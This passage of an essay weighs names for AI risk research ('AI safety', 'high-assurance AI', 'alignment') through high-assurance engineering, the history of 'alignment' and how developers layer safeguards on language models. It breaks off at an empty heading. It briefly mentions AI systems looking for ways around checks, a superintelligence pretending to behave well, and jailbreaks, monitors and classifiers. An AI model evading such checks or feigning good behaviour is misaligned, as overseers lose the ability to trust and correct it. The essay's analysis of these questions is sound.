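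His first reason was immediately challenged by a secondhand report that military leaders dislike "safety" because they are interested in weapons. Someone suggested that they might prefer "alignment", since it could mean "safe for everyone except our targets". Another reader doubted that people with so much responsibility could be so juvenile, and asked for a better explanation.

The commenter then explained by comparison with guns. "Safety" can mean knowing how to handle a firearm safely, or it can mean that firearms are dangerous and the government should ban them. Military leaders may fully support safe handling but strongly oppose a ban. The commenter still preferred "safety" as the general term and suggested saying "control" to anyone who took "safety" as a call for a ban.

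Real arguments about guns show how hard it is to keep the two meanings apart. *Advice Column Illustrates Bad Thinking on Firearm Safety* (2024), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, says that the site's writers use "gun safety" to mean being safe with a gun, while campaigners such as Shannon Watts use it as a euphemism for gun control. This is one side's description of the other, but it does show that gun-rights supporters hear the word as a call for a ban when they expect the speaker to want one. The article still insists that actual gun safety is important, so its author has not given up the word.

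This fits Yudkowsky's story about nuclear power, in which the same phrase raises different suspicions depending on who uses it. It also fits the answer Byrnes evidently gave, that he had been thinking of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has had programmes called Safe Documents, Safe Genes and Safe Autonomy. He granted that the agency might not be representative. DARPA also pays for the technology in question, so nobody is likely to suspect it of wanting a ban, as they might suspect an institute that warns of extinction.

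### Where listeners stop

The ladder argument fails if most people never get past the first rung. In an invented example, a speaker describes the field to 100 researchers as "AI safety". Sixty want to hear more, and 20 of them follow the explanation to the end. Another 100 researchers hear a more accurate but stranger name. Only 25 want to hear more, but 20 of them follow the explanation to the end. Either way, 20 people understand the work, but "AI safety" also leaves 40 people who are interested and believe that safety means patches, compared with five for the other name.

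The name "AI safety" has brought the field some extra supporters without doing any harm if those 40 simply wish the researchers well. But if they award grants or draft rules, they may fund patches and believe they have dealt with the problem.

The argument also works better in a conversation than in a job advertisement or a line in a budget, where nobody is there to explain. It also needs the explanation to be definite. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), no consensus has emerged in practice about which research counts as AI safety, so two people who start from the same name may hear quite different accounts of the work.

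The labels people choose for themselves are poor evidence of how well they understand the arguments about extinction from AI. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* reports that Yarin Gal, a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. He almost certainly knew of those arguments. He may have understood them and disagreed, or just disliked the label.

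It would be more useful to ask people some months later what they remember. Vael Gates did something like this after interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for signs that a conversation would have lasting effects, and described the analysis as messy. But the interviews didn't compare names, so they can't show whether "AI safety" helps people progress from where they started or leaves them there.

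To test this directly, organisers could invite AI researchers to the same talk under different, randomly assigned titles and count who came. Six months later, they would ask everyone they had invited, including those who stayed away, to describe the work in their own words. If "AI safety" drew a bigger audience, and its members described designing a whole system as often as the audiences drawn by other titles did, Muehlhauser would be right. If they still described a list of dangers to block, even after hearing the talk, the name would be reinforcing the view it was supposed to help them move past.

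## The case for "high-assurance AI"

The main argument for "high-assurance AI" is that computer scientists who already know the term "high assurance" should picture roughly the right kind of work. Engineers who build flight controls or railway signals use it for designing a whole system, from the start, around the evidence they will need. The strength of the argument depends on how closely these engineers' methods resemble what MIRI wanted to do.

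### What the term means in computing

Assurance depends on evidence. Suppose two factories use identical controllers, but only one has the proofs and test records. The controllers are equally safe, but only that factory has high assurance in its controller. Calling an AI system "high-assurance" is therefore a claim about how good people's reasons are for expecting it to behave a certain way, whereas calling it "safe" is a claim about the behavior itself.

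Engineers differ on what else the term implies. *Your car can probably be hacked*, a UMBC notice of a talk, gives the definition from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme: a high-assurance system works correctly and has "appropriate safety and security properties".

In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whether engineers could build a complex system for general performance and then patch it until it was high-assurance. Pierce said the answer depended on the definition. Quite a few people call software "high-assurance" only if its developers considered safety or security from day one, which rules out patching by definition. Pierce suggested a broader meaning, roughly "very good resistance to malicious penetration and catastrophic failure". Under that definition,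 whether patching can work is a factual question, and he thought high assurance was extremely difficult to add later.

### How engineers get it

In an invented example, engineers are designing a controller for the doors of an underground train. They begin with hazard analysis, which means listing the ways the system could hurt people and tracing how each might happen. The doors might open while the train is moving, close on a passenger or stay shut during a fire. The engineers can't deal with these hazards one at a time, because a rule that keeps the doors shut whenever there is any doubt would trap people in a fire.

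They then write a specification, which might require the doors to stay locked unless both speed sensors read zero or someone has pulled the emergency handle. It also has to cover what happens when the two readings differ.

Next they restrict the design so that they can analyse it. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) planned a computer for real-time control using only techniques that mathematics can describe completely. They gave up more powerful or flexible algorithms whose performance they could study only by simulation and testing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that engineers should keep the number of interacting components low so that they can calculate the system's reliability. The door controller would therefore be a short program with a fixed set of states, separate from the one that runs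 the air conditioning.

The engineers can now prove that the program meets its specification. They can instead test every possible input, but only if they have kept the design small. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a simple test set-up that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Suppose the door controller's response depends only on three whole numbers between 0 and 255 and three yes-or-no signals. At that speed, a 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million combinations in under four hours. Adding a fourth number with the same range would increase the time to 39 days, and adding a fifth would increase it to 27 years.

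Independent reviewers then look for mistakes that the designers missed. One of them might point out that a train can slide on wet rails with its wheels locked, so both sensors read zero while the train is still moving. The proof would be valid, but the doors would still open because the specification was wrong.

Finally, the engineers write a safety case, in which they claim that the doors are acceptably safe on this line, break that claim into smaller ones about each hazard, and give the evidence for each. If the operator runs the trains on a different line, somebody has to check whether the argument still holds.

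### Why they don't just test it

Some industries require very low failure rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The system is also likely to be one of many critical systems on each aircraft, so they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

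Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. Its probability of running for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*). If *r* is 3/*n*, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and at higher failure rates it is even lower. So after *n* hours without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one failure per billion hours, they need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

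Testers could run many copies at once, but this doesn't help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one in ten billion per hour. They calculated that testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

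Finding bugs, fixing them and projecting the improvement forward doesn't save much time either. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs and estimated that the last bug that had to be removed from each would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years or so. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out was another long run without failures.

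Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, and its designers can do little to lower that rate.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Yudkowsky raised this issue in the October 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy published. He trusted statistical guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says", but was suspicious of stretching them further. If an AI becomes superintelligent or rewrites itself, it enters circumstances the tests did not cover, so even 340,000 years of good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of how it would behave.

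According to a NASA page, developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) because nobody can measure such reliability. This is a good reason to use the most rigorous methods available, but it doesn't show that those methods achieve one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help but wouldn't solve the problem. They concluded that nobody knew how to validate such extreme dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

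Regulators certify aircraft anyway, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this can be reasonable. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. But at the start, regulators only need confidence in perhaps the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are flying. They can get it by combining the test flights with the evidence that the software has no faults. Six months without a failure then helps to justify the next six, with a larger fleet.

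This works because people can ground the aircraft and investigate if something goes wrong. Muehlhauser thought a self-improving AGI would be too capable for its makers to test it, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. If he was right, they would need most of their evidence of its safety before switching it on.

### seL4 and HACMS

The best-known success of this kind of engineering is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls programs' access to memory and hardware). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, completed a proof that its code does what its specification requires. By their count, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, while designing and writing the kernel took just over two. The proof assumed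 that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of lower-level code worked correctly.

If the effort grew only in proportion to the size of the program, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. That is a lot of work, but imaginable for something on which many lives depend. Someone must also be able to specify what the program should do, which is harder.

Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher, started HACMS at DARPA with seL4 in mind. In the interview *Professor Kathleen Fisher* (Iskander, 2018), she recalls wanting to apply the mathematics behind seL4 and a verified compiler to operating-system software more widely. A slide in her *High Assurance Systems* (Fisher, 2011) illustrates DARPA's concern with the example of a car that researchers had hacked so that its speedometer read 140 miles per hour while it was in park.

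In 2015, DARPA had a team of professional attackers try to hack Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter whose software the HACMS engineers had rebuilt. The attackers had six weeks and started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, which was more access than a real enemy could expect. They could not reach the flight controls from there.

Six weeks is only about 1,000 hours, but an hour of work by skilled attackers is far more informative than an hour of random testing because they look for weaknesses. The result is impressive evidence about hacking, but not about safety in general, since a helicopter that nobody can hack can still fly into a hill if its specification doesn't mention hills.

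### What the engineers told Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser interviewed several of these engineers in the months before he proposed replacing "Friendly AI". He asked Kathleen Fisher why HACMS had to start from a clean slate. She replied that existing code is much harder to verify than code written with verification in mind. A program works only if certain conditions always hold, but programmers often don't write these conditions down, and rediscovering them later to prove the program correct can take a very long time. Programmers who know from the start that they must prove something about their code can also choose the version that makes the proof easiest.

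Pierce had seen the same thing with Unison, a program that keeps copies of files on different machines identical. He and his collaborators wrote down beforehand that, when it finished, every part of the file systems must be either synchronised or unchanged. A user can kill the program, the connection can drop or a machine can restart, so the condition has to hold at every moment. They had to take extra care in many parts of the code, often for subtle reasons, and Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to find all those places later.

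He also asked friends in his field, and most of them said nobody could make a complex system really secure after it was built. A few suggested exceptions, including SELinux, which adds access controls to the Linux operating system. Pierce said SELinux does nothing against attacks on the core of Linux, but he had heard that it protects web applications very well in some situations. So engineers can sometimes add a particular protection later, even if they can't make the whole system trustworthy.

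The interview also shows how far short of full verification experts can fall even when they start from scratch. Pierce was working on SAFE, a new computer design meant to resist network attacks. His team had hoped to verify the whole operating system, but it was too large and changed too quickly. Instead, they proved properties of simplified models and tested larger parts with random inputs. When Muehlhauser asked how much confidence this gave him, Pierce guessed that a finished SAFE would score 4 on a rough scale where a well-engineered, unverified system scores 1 and a fully verified one scores 8.

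Pierce didn't go up to 10 because every proof depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware behaves correctly. An attacker who can reach the processor with a hair dryer may make that assumption false. Muehlhauser mentioned sceptics who think proof adds little security because many weaknesses come from dangers that nobody thought to specify. Pierce agreed that a proof doesn't rule those out. He still thought that writing a specification helps a lot, because somebody has to think carefully about what the system is for, and that attempting the proof then exposes mistakes in the specification.

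In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, how such methods could cope with larger AI systems. Fisher proposed separating the part that makes the important decisions and keeping it as small as possible, because proof becomes impractical for large programs. Other modules would draw up plans, and the small part would choose between them for explicit reasons. He hoped the small part would need 100 or 1,000 logical rules, where another kind of system might need a network of 100,000 nodes.

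Even then, the properties people care about are hard to prove. Someone might want a robot to have at least an 80 per cent chance of replying within 30 seconds, which combines time with probability. They may also want to know whether the robot believed anyone had asked it. Fisher's group could verify either a decision-making program or probabilities, and was still working on ways to combine the two.

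Both Fishers also described something that resembled a safety module. Kathleen Fisher recommended the "Simplex Architecture", in which a monitor watches an intelligent system and hands control to a simple backup if the system is about to exceed its safe limits. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the intelligent system. Michael Fisher thought a governor like Arkin's, which checks a robot's proposed actions, could count as a version of his own architecture.

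This weakens the contrast between high assurance and an added module. The engineers plan the whole arrangement in advance, but the plan can include a simple, verified check around something they don't understand. Its success depends on whether they can state the safe limits and whether the system will look for ways around the check, as in the objection to patches.

### Poorly engineered systems

On 21 January 2014, Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. According to a paraphrased summary from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication might be putting researchers off more than unfamiliarity with the arguments. He would have begun with the bad outcomes that poorly engineered systems cause. People increasingly rely on autonomous systems and will probably continue to, so engineers need to learn how to avoid unacceptable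 software errors.

Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". One advantage of this approach is that researchers can accept it without believing anything unusual about superintelligence. Steinhardt, for example, disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website but thought the problem was really important.

He also preferred to think of a sliding scale from existing systems to those a few decades away, since people make better progress on a hard problem when they can work up to it. Muehlhauser doubted that the scale was smooth. He thought a self-improving AGI was a different kind of problem from a very safe self-driving car, although work on the car might produce useful ideas.

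Some people disliked Muehlhauser's draft because they feared it would lead researchers to do work of little value. He had some evidence for this from MIRI's workshops, where by far the most novel progress had come from people who asked how an AI would use a result. Others could work all day on closely related problems without contributing anything useful to Friendly AI. The name "high-assurance AI" might have the same drawback, since it would attract experts who already know how to prove things about programs and might just keep doing that.

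According to Steinhardt, people who analyse programs are fairly good at proving that a program meets its formal requirements, but it is much harder to write formal requirements that match what people intuitively want. He said few researchers worked on that problem because they saw no good way to begin. The specification for the train doors takes a page or two, but writing one for an AGI may be most of the problem.

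Muehlhauser hoped for an AI modelled on seL4, with a small, verified core that makes its decisions, surrounded by unverified modules for vision, movement and planning. He thought that in a couple of decades engineers might be able to verify a core a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. A thousandfold increase would mean nearly nine million lines of code. He admitted that this would still leave the question of what values the AI should have once it was smarter than people.

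Steinhardt was not convinced that anyone needed to prove such systems safe. In the 2013 discussion he had also objected to comparisons with the Mars rover, saying that its engineers could take advantage of a very restricted environment because there is "not that much stuff" in space. Muehlhauser agreed, and took this to mean that a superintelligence would need a lot more work. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons might help people who had never considered what it takes to verify a computer chip or send a probe to Mars, but warned that AI would be harder.

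### Two objections to the name

Yudkowsky praised "high-assurance AI" only moderately in the comments under *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*. He offered it as a fallback because it would at least make people imagine something closer to MIRI's research, "having to design things from scratch to support certain guarantees". The name also avoided the word "safe".

Another reader decided to use "high-assurance AGI" instead of "Friendly AI" from then on. This reader argued that people already know what high-assurance software is, and that the name might also cover approaches MIRI had not traditionally taken. Someone replied that the general public doesn't know the term, and that it sounds a little like something from *Dilbert*, the comic strip about office life.

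Muehlhauser liked the comparison with autopilots and Mars rovers, but his main objection was that nobody would believe in the project. To him, "high assurance AGI" sounded a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord." He thought people would never expect as much assurance about an AGI as they have about the fairly limited software that controls European trains.

He called this disbelief reasonable, and the long work on seL4 and Pierce's trouble with SAFE support him. Modern AI systems also learn most of their behaviour from data, and whether anyone can give comparable guarantees about them is a separate question. One reader answered that the problem was hard and that MIRI shouldn't shy away from saying so. That answer is honest, but it gives doubtful researchers no reason to think they could make progress.

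The objection is weaker if the name describes an aim. Littlewood and Strigini argued that requirements such as one failure in a billion hours are meaningful even when nobody can show that a system meets them. Researchers could likewise call their subject "high-assurance AI" without claiming to have built any. But the phrase is an adjective and a noun, like "safe AI", so a company could use it to describe a product.

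Yudkowsky conceded that the name also fails to convey that low-assurance AIs "automatically kill you with probability ~1". In ordinary engineering, low assurance is normal and often sensible. Kathleen Fisher agreed with Muehlhauser that code is much easier to write when many behaviours are acceptable and nothing terrible happens if it goes wrong, as with a program that chooses advertisements. An engineer may therefore take "high-assurance AI" to mean an expensive version for special uses, and assume that a cheaper version will do for everything else. Yudkowsky believed that people would not survive a self-improving AI built with low assurance.

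Steinhardt would probably have considered this omission an advantage. He thought it was hard to justify great confidence in either a good or a bad outcome, and that people could see the case for working on the problem without such confidence. People who share his doubts can join the work under a name that doesn't imply death is nearly certain.

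## The case for "alignment"

"Alignment" was not among the candidates in Muehlhauser's June 2014 post. It caught on after that November, when Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, joined a discussion of "the myth of AI" on Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays. Russell wrote that the goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. He called this the "value alignment problem".

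He used a little mathematics to explain why a mismatch could matter. Suppose a machine can adjust *n* quantities, but its goal depends on only *k* of them. It will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. In an invented example, an AI system draws up a city's bus timetable and staff rota, and its goal includes only punctuality and cost. If longer shifts save even a little money, it will schedule drivers to work for as long as they can stay awake.

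Russell thought this problem was part of AI itself, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research, and he wanted the whole field to change its aim. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, repeated his appeal on 8 December 2014 in a notice titled *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

### Who chose the word

According to a MIRI staff member who had briefly discussed the origin of "alignment" with Yudkowsky, MIRI and Russell were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, and both disliked Bostrom's "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began using it. Soares skimmed this account and said it didn't quite fit his memory, though it might be better than nothing.

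In the Arbital article *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But when the host of a later event asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper, and it is unclear whether Russell knew of it. These accounts are consistent if Russell passed on a phrase he had met elsewhere. He was not very attached to it. He later wrote of "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* refers to "the problem of control", which is close to the name he had supposedly disliked.

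In its December 2014 research agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Yudkowsky's Arbital page dates from March 2015, but he revised it until January 2017, and in earlier versions he called the subject "value alignment theory".

Paul Christiano, a researcher who wrote the blog "AI Control", took longer to adopt "alignment". In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016), he treated the three words as names for increasingly specific problems. "AI safety" covered everything, "AI control" meant keeping a system from pursuing the wrong thing, and "value alignment" meant working out how to build systems that share human preferences. He gave up this scheme in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI emailed about a dozen people suggesting "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". Christiano had no strong feelings about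 terminology and went along with the others, though he later suspected he had misunderstood Bensinger.

In April 2018 another researcher, Rohin Shah, used the word "alignment" in the first issue of his newsletter on the subject. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, got its name that July.

Even the reason for the change is in dispute. When the AI researcher David Krueger published a post about the word in 2023, one commenter remembered "alignment" as a new label that the AI safety community needed because "AI safety" had become popular and vague. Another had the impression that it was never a rebranding.

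### Rockets and bridges

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defined "AI alignment" as the study of how to build very capable AI systems so that using them leads to "good outcomes in the real world". He wanted people to picture pointing a rocket in a particular direction. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it.

He also had a new complaint about the term "AI safety", which he thought understated how far good behaviour ought to be part of building an advanced system. He argued that building an advanced AI and getting it to produce good outcomes are not separate tasks, just as engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, has made the same comparison, saying that nobody building a bridge leaves it to a few "bridge not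 falling down engineers" to keep it up.

The rocket comparison supports the view that safety is part of building AI better than it supports the word "alignment". The rocket is a poor example even of that, because if people build it first and point it afterwards, those are two separate tasks. "Safety" is also an ordinary word in fields where it is plainly part of the design, such as aviation and nuclear power, and few outsiders conclude that aircraft designers can ignore crashes.

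Yudkowsky was also describing how AI research ought to be, not how it was in 2014. In another essay for Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers treated a machine's goal as coming from outside. If a machine brilliantly maximises a bad goal, they say its decisions are great and the goal isn't its fault. A bridge engineer could hardly excuse a collapse that way. AI researchers had therefore already split off the part of the work that Yudkowsky considered inseparable, and anyone who wanted to do that part needed a name for it.

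### Whether the work needs a name

The argument counts against Yudkowsky's own term, "alignment", as much as against "AI safety", since bridge engineers have no theory of "bridge alignment" either. One participant in the 2023 discussion accepted this and suggested calling the work of making AI systems do what people want "AI engineering", which only has to be distinguished from "AI science". The participant thought that nearly all machine-learning researchers see themselves as doing one or the other, and that it annoys them when a small community acts as if nobody else cared whether systems work as intended.

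A special name may also encourage other people to think the work isn't their job. A company with an alignment team can easily come to expect that team to fix whatever its other engineers build.

The practical reply is that work without a name is hard to fund, teach or find. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano offered funding for projects that advance alignment more than they advance AI in general. If he had asked for good "AI engineering", he could not have stated that condition, and nearly every AI laboratory could have applied. Daniel Eth wrote an introduction for BlueDot, which runs courses on "technical AI alignment". A student who knows that phrase can search for the courses.

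This is evidence that funders and teachers use the name, though a careful description might have worked equally well for them. It also isn't evidence for "alignment" in particular. An economist who teaches undergraduates at Smith College prefers "AI safety" because newcomers find it far clearer.

A commenter on Russell's 2014 essay saw a commercial advantage in "AI goal alignment". The commenter imagined a firm whose share-trading program rewrites its own code. The firm would want proof that each new version still had the goal of making the firm money, so it might pay for MIRI's kind of research without thinking about the fate of humanity.

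The case for having no name would be much stronger if all AI researchers already worked on alignment. Bridge builders all intend their bridges to stay up, so they don't need a special word for bridges that do. If AI researchers dropped the name before they all did this work, it would be harder to find and no more common.

### One system under three definitions

People who agreed on the word "alignment" soon meant different things by it. A MIRI staff member traced the split to "Friendly AI". Russell had taken that name to mean giving an AI good goals that make it defer to people, while MIRI meant an AI that behaves well, however its designers achieve that.

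Russell's "value alignment" concerns the machine's goals. On Edge he suggested that a robot could learn what people value by watching them. A robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning would learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, but wouldn't learn to want coffee. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint that "value alignment" suggests an AI with the same values as people. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell also denies that alignment means installing one official morality, saying that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of human values to put into a machine.

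In an April 2018 essay, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He later called this kind of alignment "intent alignment". He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what counts as a motive in a machine.

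MIRI uses "alignment" more broadly, to cover whatever helps produce good outcomes from powerful AI, including confining a system or limiting what it can do.

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply under a human manager. Here are three versions of it:

- **Obedient:** the manager wants to save money by releasing sewage upstream of another town, and the system does it.
- **Mistaken:** the manager and the system both want people to have clean water, but the system is wrong about a chemical and poisons them.
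- **Confined:** the system cares only about cheap pumping, but engineers have locked the controls so that it cannot cut back on treatment, and the water is clean.

| Version | Russell: good goals | Christiano: trying to do what the operator wants | MIRI: good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | No | Yes | No |
| Mistaken | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confined | No | No | Yes |

The mistaken system passes Russell's test because he distinguishes a machine's goal from its model of the world, and only the model is wrong. Yudkowsky defined a field of research, not a property of a system, so the last column simplifies his definition slightly by showing whether each version produces the kind of result the field is meant to achieve.

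MIRI sometimes used "alignment" more narrowly. In its agenda for machine learning, Taylor and her co-authors (2016) wrote about aligning systems with their designers' intentions. By then MIRI's researchers expected AI to advance too quickly for anyone to work out humanity's ideal preferences first. They asked how to get an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without doing anything strange or disruptive, a problem that requires almost no moral philosophy.

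According to the MIRI staff member, though, Yudkowsky didn't want "alignment" to mean only doing what a particular person or company asks. He thought that if it did, idealistic young people would conclude that the field existed to make AI useful to the powerful.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano called the "good outcomes" definition "extremely bad" in the 2023 discussion. Most people who work on AI believe they are helping it produce good outcomes, so nearly all of them would count as alignment researchers. The definition would include work on AI ethics, on sharing the benefits more fairly, and even on making systems more capable, if that made a good outcome more likely. It would also include teaching an AI to be better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war. He had assumed Yudkowsky was speaking loosely and hadn't realised that anyone took the definition seriously.

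Wei Dai, who had argued with Christiano about this since 2018, suggested including only problems that AI makes much worse and problems that the design of AI systems might help to solve. That still includes a great deal of ordinary AI research. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets a more definite target for superintelligent AI, which is to avoid losing control of it while getting access to its main benefits. Researchers can at least ask whether their work is relevant to that target.

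Christiano himself defined alignment broadly in his funding call, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". That definition alone would not have ruled out most AI research, so he had to add that he wanted work on existential risk, and work that did more for alignment than for AI in general.

Christiano's narrow definition also has a drawback. Dai worried that an AI with the best intentions might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or persuade them with wrong philosophical arguments. Christiano's definition treats these as failures of competence, and Dai thought that excluding them from "alignment" made them look less important. Christiano partly agreed. He had written that he disliked broader definitions because they included less urgent problems, but he now thought it was wrong to use a definition to rank research. Shah still found it useful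 to separate motives from competence. He argued that an AI that is trying to do what people want will make mistakes, but seems much less likely to cause human extinction.

They also argued about who had used the word first. Christiano thought the Arbital page was later than his own usage, then found that he had misread its date. But an earlier definition isn't necessarily a better one, and both sides could avoid most of the confusion by writing "intent alignment" when they mean the narrow sense. *Don't Call It AI Alignment* quotes a comment in which Bensinger still considered "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of the work, though he granted that it conflicts with the meanings Russell and Christiano gave it.

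### After language models

In his 2023 post, Krueger distinguished three uses of "alignment": getting AI systems to do what people want, getting them to *try* to do it, and the community trying to prevent human extinction from AI. He wanted to keep the word for the second, intent alignment. The first use raises the question of whether most AI research is already about that, much as Christiano had complained. The third makes intent alignment sound like the only way to reduce the risk of extinction.

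By then the first use had become common, and Krueger's 2026 post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, explains why. When researchers introduced the word, most of their colleagues weren't thinking about the problem, and many doubted that it was real or found talk of an AI's goals silly. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, changed that. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. But if someone typed a few English names of fruit with their French translations, and then "Apple", it would probably continue with "Pomme". The model could already translate, and alignment techniques taught it to act as if it wanted to do so when asked.

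Companies now had a commercial reason to work on alignment, much as the 2014 commenter had hoped. Krueger writes that problems he had worked on for years went from "nonsense" to central almost overnight. But many researchers now used "alignment" to mean only that a language model did what people wanted, which also depends on whether it is able to.

He thinks the word now makes the situation look better than it is, in five ways. Developers who call a model "aligned" may mean only that it seems aligned to them, which leaves open whether anyone can check. Like "safe", the adjective also sounds absolute, although no AI has ever been perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is enough.

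The other three concern what people infer from success. Progress with a translation app, which only has to translate when asked, may mean little for an agent that acts on its own. Such an agent may need to share its owner's values closely, because the owner may not be able to take back control. Methods that work now may also fail on a superintelligence, which could pretend to behave well, or could work quite differently because other AIs had designed it. And an AI may be perfectly aligned with a company that puts profit before people, as the obedient water system was with its manager.

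Krueger supports this with his own reading of how researchers talk, and he doesn't report what their audiences understood. His distinctions are still useful, since a company could truthfully say that its model follows instructions well and leave a reader believing that it is harmless. But the word can also make an ordinary error sound like evidence of bad motives, if someone says "misalignment" when a model gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one.

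## Is safety added to an AI system or built into it?

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "safe AI" because he expected people to imagine the same AI as before with a conscience module attached. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released two Claude products that come close to that picture. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Anthropic did the same with the next version on 9 November.

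But Mythos still has safety training, because Anthropic had already trained the shared model to act on the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Some of the safety is therefore in a layer that Anthropic can loosen for chosen customers, and some is in the weights that everybody gets.

### Where safety work enters

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They can influence the model's later behaviour by choosing what goes into the collection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment work that ran from the composition of this data to the grading of the model's answers during later training. Selecting the data is the kind of design choice Yudkowsky had in mind, since developers make it before the system exists and can't easily change it afterwards.

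The next stage is *post-training*, in which developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for behaving well, until it acts as an assistant and refuses some requests. This changes the same weights that hold the model's abilities, so nobody can identify a separate part that contains the safety. Post-training can be a design choice or a patch, depending on its aim. Anthropic uses its constitution to shape the model's behaviour in general. Training a model to resist one trick that testers found is much more like patching. OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing, much as programmers check that old fixes still work.

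Developers can then put *classifiers* around the finished model. These are usually separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block some of them. They are the nearest thing to Arkin's ethical governor, and they fit the image of a module well. But when the governor blocked an action, it requested another from the robot's planner, while a classifier in a chat just stops the answer.

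Finally, developers monitor models in use. OpenAI looks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have Astra operate tools, and reports that this takes a lot of computing power. The company regards alignment as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. A monitor is also a module, but developers learn from the behaviour it catches what to fix in the next model.

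Companies combine all of these approaches. To counter cyber abuse, OpenAI layers trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of offenders. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, the company adds sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computing environment) and calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth". Some safety work therefore does consist of adding a module, as people on the first rung of Muehlhauser's ladder imagine.

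### How well a module works

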